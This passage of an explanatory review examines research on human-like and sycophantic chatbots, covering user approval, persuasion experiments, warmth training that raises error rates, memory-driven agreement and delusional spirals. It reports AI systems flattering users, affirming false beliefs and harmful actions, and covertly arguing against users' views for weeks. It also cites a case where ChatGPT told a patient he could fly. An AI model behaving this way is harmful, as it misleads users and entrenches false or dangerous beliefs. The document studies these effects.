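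The results differed by country. In Brazil, human-like design made people more willing to use the AI again and more likely to see it as a friend, and they reported trusting it more. In Japan, a human-like presentation without the warmth had the opposite effect on all three. There were 108 comparisons (six countries, six outcomes and three human-like versions, each compared with the plainest one), so about five would look significant by chance alone. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. They give good reason not to assume that a design that works in Brazil will work in Japan, but they don't establish what users in either country want.

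### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees?

The evidence that people like agreement is stronger. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the default version had no special instructions. At the end of a test in which a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the default version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

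In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of these versions. They rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction, giving it an average satisfaction score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the default. They also trusted it less than the default, even though it had been the most reliable on the test. The sycophantic versions did no better than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views about 72% to 80% of the time on three standard tests. A company seeking users' approval would therefore have had no reason to make this model either more or less sycophantic.

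Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so the accurate version may have scored badly because it disagreed with people or because it did so coldly. Testing a version that corrects people warmly would help show which explanation is right. The answer matters to companies that want both accuracy and approval.

The approval didn't lead to longer conversations. People exchanged an average of 3.3 to 3.6 messages with each version, and the difference wasn't significant. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on two emails they had written, and neither the number of exchanges nor the quality of the final emails differed significantly between versions. These are weak tests of engagement, since paid participants had a task to finish and the policy discussions stopped after seven exchanges.

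Hall and Hart (2026) asked more directly whether people would use a chatbot again in *Does AI encourage lax thinking…?* As Lee explains in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people discussed their own relationship problems with one of three chatbots: one that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model in its default form. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed answers. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

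Based on these results, a company that measured engagement by how much people write would choose the challenging chatbot, while one that measured it by whether people want to come back would choose the validating one. The experiment covered a single conversation on one kind of problem, and it measured whether people felt they had learned something, not whether they made better decisions. In a separate experiment that Cheng led with more than 2,400 participants, people were also more willing to return to an agreeable chatbot than to a critical one, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*.

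### What keeps people coming back

In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trials, people at first found relationship-seeking versions of a chatbot clearly more engaging than other versions, but the difference shrank with repeated use. A company that relied on first impressions would overestimate how much people will enjoy such a chatbot a month later.

Companies' own tests measure return visits, but they rarely isolate the effect of a human-like manner. OpenAI's HH brought test users back more often, but it was both effusive and sycophantic. Chai's retention also rose, but there is no record of how the wording of its replies had changed. These results show that a combination of qualities can bring users back, but not that a human-like manner alone would have the same effect.

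The evidence that users prefer human-like products is much stronger among people who want a companion. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants chose the app Nomi over Replika because its pictures looked like a normal person. Another tried to leave Kindroid, a rival app, but went back because the characters' faces moved when they talked. He thought his companion was worth the $40 he spent on it, partly because it claimed to share his experience of being autistic in a family that didn't understand. Even among these users, one was frustrated that her companion turned every subject to sex, and another disliked that her companion acted jealous of her real boyfriend.

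Human-likeness is much of what companion app customers pay for. In a general assistant, it competes with qualities such as brevity and accuracy, and someone fixing a spreadsheet has little use for it. An average across all AI users can therefore show almost no preference for human-like replies even though a smaller group will pay for them every month. A company that sells one model to both groups has to decide whose preferences to train on.

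## Does a human-like manner make an AI more persuasive?

In a 2025 article in the journal PNAS, Sandra Peter, Kai Riemer and Jevin West argued that human-like chatbots are especially persuasive. Such a chatbot can write with apparent empathy, infer a user's traits from what they type, and converse so much like a person that users may not notice the difference. On this view, a company that makes its chatbot more human-like to keep customers also makes it better at changing their minds, whether or not the company intends to.

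Experiments provide strong evidence that chatbots can change people's minds, but much weaker evidence that a human-like manner is the reason.

### How far one conversation moves political views

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 UK adults and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, had a conversation, and rated it again. In the treatment group, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the statement. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

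The average persuasive chatbot moved people 9.4 percentage points towards its side compared with the control group, and moved those who had disagreed at the start 15.2 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but it was a smaller study.

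Opinions of well-known candidates move less. In a 2025 study in Nature, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*), which is more than the average political advertisement achieves. People who opposed the candidate moved by roughly 2 to 4 points, and people who already agreed with the chatbot hardly moved (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced shifts of ten points or more, perhaps because fewer people had made up their minds.

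Part of the change lasts for weeks. A month after talking to GPT-4o, the British participants kept 36% to 42% of their initial shift, so a nine-point change would have shrunk to between three and four points. In the American study, about a third of the shift remained after a month.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. The models moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

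### Which changes made chatbots more persuasive

The 2025 experiments also tested what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another.

| Change to the chatbot | Added opinion shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, in open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, in commercial models | 0.6 |
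| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The second and third rows describe Chai Research's method, in which a scoring model chooses among candidate replies (here at least 12). This scoring model predicted whether the user's opinion would change instead of whether the user would keep talking. A company that already selects replies for engagement could therefore use much the same software to select for persuasion.

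Most of these changes seem to work by adding factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points and make 22 such claims per conversation, compared with an average of fewer than six. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values were less persuasive than the instruction to give information.

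The extra claims were also less reliable. Another model, validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 30% of the claims in the most persuasive combination as inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to invent information increased its false claims without making it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making more claims, not the reason the chatbot persuaded people. Lin and colleagues also found that providing factual claims was among the best predictors of persuasion, and that these claims were sometimes wrong, more often when the chatbot supported a right-leaning candidate.

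Ordinary commercial training can have a large effect too. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The newer version dates from about the same time as GG, the sycophantic model that OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH, and may be the same model. The additional information it gave is a better explanation for its advantage than its friendlier manner. The advantage was largest when researchers told it to use facts, and it then made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation.

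### Experiments that change the manner

To measure the effect of warmth alone, researchers have to keep the arguments the same. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) did this in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 people about an invented city, Harborview, that was planning a flood barrier. In the scenario, experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again.

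The assistant had four versions, all using the same prewritten arguments. The warm version praised the user's question and added emojis. Another explained the arguments through the user's job, studies or hobbies. A third did both, and a plain version did neither.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive, measured by how much people's confidence in the experts changed. Adding only warmth or only tailored explanations reduced the effect. Adding both restored it, but did not make the assistant more persuasive than the plain one. People who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded, but neither warmth nor tailoring detectably affected persuasion by changing how much people trusted the assistant. In all four groups, most people who had initially approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

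This result is evidence against the simple idea that warmth persuades, but the experiment tested a rather crude kind of warmth. The warm version used emojis, which may look out of place in a discussion of flood defences. It also included praise, so Yazan and colleagues varied flattery as well as manner. The city was invented, so participants had no earlier opinion to defend.

Human names and informal language don't reliably increase trust either. In the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, they had no overall effect on trust, even when combined with sociable conversation. By contrast, in *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people who could adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders found it more human-like and reported more trust. They may have trusted it because they could control it, and the study didn't measure their opinions.

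*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether reminding people that they are talking to a machine helps them resist persuasion, as it should if they are persuaded because they forget. Among 1,500 people, a label identifying the chatbot as AI changed persuasion by less than a tenth of a point on a 0 to 100 scale, and the results ruled out an effect of more than about two points either way. The label didn't make the chatbot seem less warm either.

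Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced persuasion by 6.8 points and perceived warmth by 5.0. The two may have fallen together because warmth contributes to persuasion, or because people who expect an attempt to persuade them become wary and judge everything about the chatbot more harshly. But the AI in Lin and colleagues' study still persuaded participants even though, according to Nature Asia (2025), they knew it would try.

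The 2026 experiments with expert persuaders compared human-likeness and persuasion more directly. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI models to a debater's writing speed and limited their replies to about 50 words, instead of nearly 300. Participants, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, rated the slower, briefer version 7.5 points out of 100 more human-like. But it was 4.2 points less persuasive and did no better than the human debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37.

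The restriction changed human-likeness and information at once, so we can't conclude from it that human-likeness has no effect. But if human-likeness helped, it didn't make up for the lost information. Rapport didn't help the human persuaders much either. Those who said they had relied on stories, their partner's values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who had relied on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which high-quality, nonjudgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

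Some social cues seem to help. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki (2025) added a second AI agent to the conversation, alongside the human participant. People changed their attitudes more when that agent accepted the argument, especially if the conversation had begun with an icebreaker, and less when it refused to be persuaded. This is the best support here for Peter, Riemer and West's argument, but the main influence was conformity with another apparent listener, and a one-to-one chatbot conversation has no other listener.

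Wording can also matter when the facts stay the same. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared three chatbots given the same facts about American defence spending. One framed them to support cuts, one to support increases, and one neutrally. Among 336 participants, the framing shifted budget preferences. However, a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts became firmer in their original view, as did over half of liberals who talked to the one favouring increases. The study varied the values the chatbots appealed to but did not vary how human they seemed.

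A human-like manner might affect what people do more than what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), how much people felt they had learned predicted how far their attitudes changed (a correlation of 0.85) but not whether they acted (−0.16). Instructing the AI to give information about the issue was the least effective way to get petition signatures. Something other than facts must have persuaded people to sign, and rapport is one possibility.

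One fundraising experiment suggests, but doesn't prove, that a human-like manner makes an AI more persuasive. People who could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children gave an average of 21 pence more after talking to an AI than after a control conversation, and about 7 pence more after talking to professional canvassers. Donors also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so they may have thought better of the AI because it had convinced them. The AI was also instructed to explain what each donation would achieve, so this information, rather than the AI's manner, may have persuaded them.

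### What training for warmth does to accuracy

A warm manner can also affect beliefs by changing what the model says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) showed this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to keep the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to imitate the rewritten replies.

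The warm models made more mistakes on questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the training raised them by 7.4 percentage points on average. The rise was 4.9 points for trivia and 8.6 for medicine. The paper's abstract puts the rise at 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these averages. When users expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.

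The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals, and they were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief.

To test whether any additional training would cause more errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models' shorter replies don't explain them either, since they accounted for less than half a point of the difference. All but the smallest warm model did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests could miss the problem.

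The experiment doesn't fully separate manner from agreement, because the warm style included validating language as well as empathy and informal wording. A model trained on validating replies may learn to validate errors. Kirk and colleagues' adjustable model showed a similar rise in sycophancy. Both studies used models that are now outdated.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not users, so they didn't measure whether anyone believed the wrong answers. The expert-persuader experiments suggest that many people would. In those experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had "lied or made things up". A warm chatbot could therefore leave people with more false beliefs than a plain one, even if it is no more persuasive.

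### Through trust, or through repeated use?

A human-like manner could make each conversation more persuasive by making people trust the chatbot more. The experiments on warmth, names and labels mostly provide evidence against this direct effect, at least on opinions about policy after a single conversation.

Warmth could increase a chatbot's influence indirectly, even if it made no single conversation more persuasive. If people return more often to a chatbot they like and tell it more about themselves, it has more chances to influence them and more information to use. Suppose a persuasive conversation moves someone 10 points, and 5% of users have one in a given month. The average shift across all users is 0.5 points. If a warmer manner raises the share to 7%, the average rises to 0.7 points. To produce the same increase through trust, warmth would have to raise the effect of each conversation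 from 10 points to 14, a bigger gain than any change in the table produced.

Extra use may not lead to persuasive conversations. In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers paid people to talk and chose the subject, whereas real users choose when to talk and what about, and many never raise politics. The British participants in the 2025 experiments stayed for seven exchanges on average, although they could have left after two with the same pay. People may therefore enjoy a political discussion once it has begun, but this doesn't show that they would start one.

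*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and gave people four weeks to get used to it. Average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one group, the assistant spent eight weeks covertly arguing against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

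Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the quiet persuasion was building up.

Velez and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of opportunities. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the first group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention.

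Missed opportunities can't explain the whole gap. If the quiet persuasion affected only the 60% who saw a mention, its effect on them was 0.034/0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark, made at most once per conversation, is weaker than a whole conversation on the subject. Some of the remarks' effect had probably also faded by the final survey, whereas participants answered questions immediately after the open conversation.

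The same assistant could persuade people when they had a reason to discuss the subject. In an earlier test, the researchers paid participants to talk to it about social media. A version instructed to be positive about social media moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A chatbot may therefore have more influence on subjects people raise themselves, such as what to buy, than it had on basic income.

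Repetition might also be more persuasive when every exposure is about the subject in question. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences. In one of its experiments, a simulated voice assistant answered participants' questions about two candidates for prime minister of Australia. The experiment compared biased answers with a control group, not voice with text, so it doesn't show that a human-sounding voice makes the answers more persuasive.

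What users disclose about themselves seems less likely to give an AI political influence. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some cases nine further details such as age and party. This increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results don't rule out an effect for AI companions, which can draw on far more information, such as months of conversations about someone's fears and family.

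Some evidence supports each step of the indirect route, since certain human-like products bring people back and conversations on a subject can change opinions about it. To test the whole route, researchers would have to randomly assign people a warm or a plain assistant, let them choose the topics, and measure both what they discussed and how their opinions changed. Velez and colleagues largely let users choose the topics, but varied the assistant's arguments rather than its warmth.

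## Do agreeable chatbots make people surer of what they already think?

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers chose a position and the chatbot argued for it. A sycophantic chatbot instead takes whatever position the user already holds. It can shift the user's opinion without offering any arguments, because people reasonably treat agreement as a sign that they are right.

### How much one agreement should count

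Suppose a user is 60% sure of a claim and believes that the chatbot agrees twice as often when a claim is true as when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A belief of 60% is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if true / chance of agreement if false) = 1.5 × 2 = 3.

If a user starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 (a belief of 60%) and doubles them when the chatbot agrees, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. If the chatbot agrees three times and the user treats the agreements as independent, the odds become 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1, or about 92%.

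If the chatbot agrees whether or not the user is right, the ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 60%. A user who doesn't know this reaches 92% without having learned anything. Even with an honest chatbot, the user can be wrong to treat the agreements as independent. If the second and third only repeat the first, the three together justify a belief of no more than 75%.

Real chatbots are probably somewhere between honest and fully sycophantic. Suppose an honest chatbot agrees with 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. A partly sycophantic one behaves the same way half the time and agrees automatically the other half, so it agrees with 90% of true claims and 70% of false ones. Its agreement should raise a user's belief only from 60% to 66%. Disagreement from either chatbot should lower the belief to 33%, but the partly sycophantic one disagrees half as often.

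### True examples that mislead

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied how a chatbot can mislead people with examples that are all true. They adapted psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a player may well guess something narrower, such as even numbers that rise by two.

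If the chatbot then offers 8-10-12, whether the example supports the guess depends on how the chatbot chose it. With even numbers up to 20, the true rule allows 1,000 ordered triples and the guess allows only eight. If the chatbot had picked a valid triple at random, 8-10-12 would be 125 times as likely under the guess as under the true rule, and the player should become much surer of the guess. But a chatbot that picks triples to match the guess would offer 8-10-12 under either rule, so the example is no evidence for the guess.

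Batista and Griffiths prove that a chatbot of this kind makes each user surer while leaving the average belief across many users unchanged. For example, suppose 100 people have the same evidence, and 60 propose one rule while 40 propose another. After seeing enough examples that match their own rule, the 60 are nearly certain of the first rule and the 40 of the second. A survey that reported only the average belief would show no change.

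In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a triple, stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
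| No instruction (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as the version instructed to confirm people's guesses. When people used a fifth version, which was instructed to praise their thinking but not how to choose triples, 11.8% found the rule, so enthusiastic praise was no more harmful than the default.

Chance could explain the gap in discovery between the confirming and contradicting versions, but not the 30-point gap in confidence. More people dropped out of the random group before the final rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group). Even if all the dropouts had kept their original confidence, the random group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points. Most people in that group never found the rule, so their loss of confidence was appropriate. The puzzle is abstract, though, and nobody started with a strong belief about it that they wanted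 to defend.

### Political opinions

In three experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues had 3,285 people discuss four political topics with chatbots built on four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them. Chatbots that challenged people's views reduced both extremity and certainty. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves better than average in intelligence, empathy and other desirable traits.

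People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A user who mistakes an agreeable chatbot for an impartial one will give its agreement too much weight, as in the 60% example.

However, the effects depended on special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models did not affect political attitudes in these experiments, while the explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable versions sometimes did. The results are therefore better evidence of what a more sycophantic product could do than of what ordinary assistants did in 2025.

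### Who was in the right?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at personal quarrels. They first compared 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with human advisers, and reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took this to mean that a model is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view.

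The 49% figure is a difference in percentage points. A table in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear side on general advice questions, while the 11 models averaged 87%. The models' rate was 48 points higher, or 2.2 times the human rate. A rate 49% higher would have been only 58%. The 49% figure seems to be the average of this 48-point gap and the gaps in two other collections, 51 and 47 points. One of those collections consists of Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate is zero by construction and a ratio can't be calculated.

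These rates leave out replies that took no clear side, which were the majority. Counting every reply to the general advice questions, GPT-4o endorsed the user's action somewhat more often than human advisers did (19% against 12%) and objected far less often (2% against 19%). The models also varied widely. When users described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, DeepSeek's model endorsed them in 71% of its replies that took a clear side, and Claude in 29%.

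The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Those who got agreement rated themselves more in the right, by 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 points on a seven-point scale in the three experiments respectively. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who got disagreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got agreement.

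Like the four-group design described at the start, the first experiment varied manner separately from agreement, but its non-agreeing replies were critical rather than neutral. Half of the replies were warm and human-like, and the other half were machine-like. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, whereas agreement changed both. In the second experiment, believing that the reply came from a human rather than an AI made no detectable difference to these judgements.

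None of the three experiments had a neutral group. In the third, the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The one-point gap could therefore come from agreement making people surer, criticism making them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. In the live chats, the agreeable version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, so the critical version was the unusual one. The experiments measured people's intentions just after the conversation, not what happened to their relationships later.

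### Thirty decisions and a group with no chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann included the missing control group. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and rating a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with either ordinary or more sycophantic instructions.

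After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them. This happened even though 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Of 249 researchers the team surveyed, 82% expected the two sides to move further apart, as they should if agreement hardens opinions.

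The other 38% may explain the result. If a user leans towards investing everything and hears two reasons for it and one against, the one against may be new to them. The chat made people's answers slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, on questions with a correct answer. People may also discount support they expect. In the 60% example, a user who knew about the partial sycophancy would go to 66%, not 75%. Weekly AI users moved towards the other side more than less frequent users did, which fits this explanation, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

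With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and the two sides ended up about as far apart as they would have been with no chat. The extra sycophancy had removed nearly all of the convergence seen with the ordinary chatbot. Users lost the benefit of talking to the chatbot but didn't become more extreme than people who had decided alone. The ordinary chatbot seemed to push people apart on only one of the 30 decisions, how much to pay for coffee. That result was marginal (p = 0.054), and chance could easily produce one or two like it among 30 decisions.

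After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people were more confident in their final decision, even though they had on average moved away from their first leaning. They were not clearly more confident that the side they had originally favoured was right.

The experiment also bears on whether companies gain from making chatbots more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, a marginal result (p < 0.10). Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to an agreeable chatbot, but that study compared it with one that told them they were wrong. Both results make sense if people prefer agreement to criticism but don't want more agreement than ordinary products already give them.

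Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including several from 2026. All the models gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. The lack of a trend is reassuring about short exchanges on economic choices, but less informative about long conversations on emotional subjects, where users may want something different.

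### One-sided information and praise

Agreement can include compliments, a verdict ("you're right") and a selection of facts that favours the user. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations and rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three related groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Readers tended to think well of an excited chatbot and badly of an obsequious one, while uncritical agreement had mixed associations with their opinions of the chatbot.

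Chatbots seem to influence opinions most through the information they select. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and certain, whereas validation increased their enjoyment. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how far apart people with opposing leanings stayed, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot suggested considering the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than their critical chatbot did.

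A company that responds to complaints about flattery may therefore change the wrong part of the chatbot's behaviour. It could remove the compliments, which annoy people, but leave the one-sided selection of facts, which is harder to notice because every fact may be true.

### Changing sides and hardening

A chatbot that always disagrees seems to have a different effect. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. The chatbot, which used the older model GPT-3.5, either opposed or supported everything the participant argued, or gave one argument for each side.

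After talking to the opposing chatbot, 59% of people changed their stated position, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the supportive one. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The difference between the opposing and supportive chatbots narrowly missed significance, since each of those groups had only 27 people. People also trusted the opposing chatbot less, so it would probably do worse in a test of user approval.

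Song and colleagues counted people who moved between agreeing, disagreeing and having no clear position. They treated a person who went from fairly sure to completely sure of the same position as unchanged, so their study can't detect people becoming surer of what they already think. Rathje and colleagues' study can, because it measured how extreme and how certain people's views were. The finding that few people switch positions after talking to a supportive chatbot is compatible with all the others becoming surer.

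A third of the people who heard only support also changed position, which is harder to explain. Some may have reconsidered simply because they had to state their reasons, or may have given a vaguer answer the second time. The study had no comparison group that didn't chat, so it can't show how much of the change in any group came from the chatbot.

The supportive chatbot didn't make people more combative, either. When participants later discussed the topic with a person who disagreed with them, those who had talked to the supportive chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges, compared with 31% among those who had talked to the opposing one.

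### What happens when the chatbot remembers the user

In nearly all these experiments, the chatbot had no prior information about the person, but commercial assistants often keep a memory of past conversations. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students ask a chatbot whatever they normally would for two weeks, about 90 questions each. The researchers then gave these histories to five models and asked them for personal advice. Another model judged whether the replies were overly agreeable, using a method adapted from work by Cheng's team.

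The largest increases in agreement mostly came from memory profiles, short summaries of what a model has learned about a user. The profiles raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. They didn't affect Llama 4 Scout, but it became 25% more agreeable when it had the full conversations. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either, so memory doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic.

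Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro also became more agreeable, by 15% and 9%, after artificial conversations unrelated to the user. For these models, part of the increase must come from having a long conversation in context rather than from information about the user.

Memory can also change how a model explains politics. The students compared explanations written with and without their history. Where a model could infer a student's political views, its explanations reflected them more closely, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred these views at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%.

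The study measured the models' replies, not whether the students became surer of anything. Still, it suggests that experiments with a chatbot that has no history with the user may underestimate sycophancy in long-term use. People may take agreement more seriously from a chatbot that knows them well, even though its agreement has become less informative.

### Delusional beliefs

In the most extreme cases, people become so sure of a false belief that nothing can change their minds. Jain and colleagues cite a man who became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. They also cite a case in which ChatGPT told a psychiatric patient that he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed hard enough. We can't tell from cases like these, or from the nearly 50 crises that the New York Times counted,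 how the same people would have fared with a less agreeable chatbot.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a user who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. They varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic instead of impartial, and counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the simulated user became more than 99% sure of something false. Spirals became more common as the chatbot was sycophantic more often. Some also occurred with a chatbot that sometimes made things up but was never sycophantic, and adding sycophancy produced more.

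United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* illustrates the loop with a user who thinks they have found a secret pattern in stock market data. The chatbot agrees with the hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot agrees with that too. A user who counts each agreement as new evidence can become almost certain within a few rounds. In the example of the 60% belief, seven agreements are enough to pass 99%.

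The simulation shows that a user can reason well and still end up with a delusional belief, but it can't show how often this happens, because real users can also ask a friend, check a textbook or grow suspicious of constant praise. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved away from their first leanings after talking to an ordinary chatbot. But they talked for three minutes about decisions such as how to divide a few dollars, while the man with the formula talked for 300 hours about a discovery he badly wanted to be real.

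## What changes in people over weeks of use?

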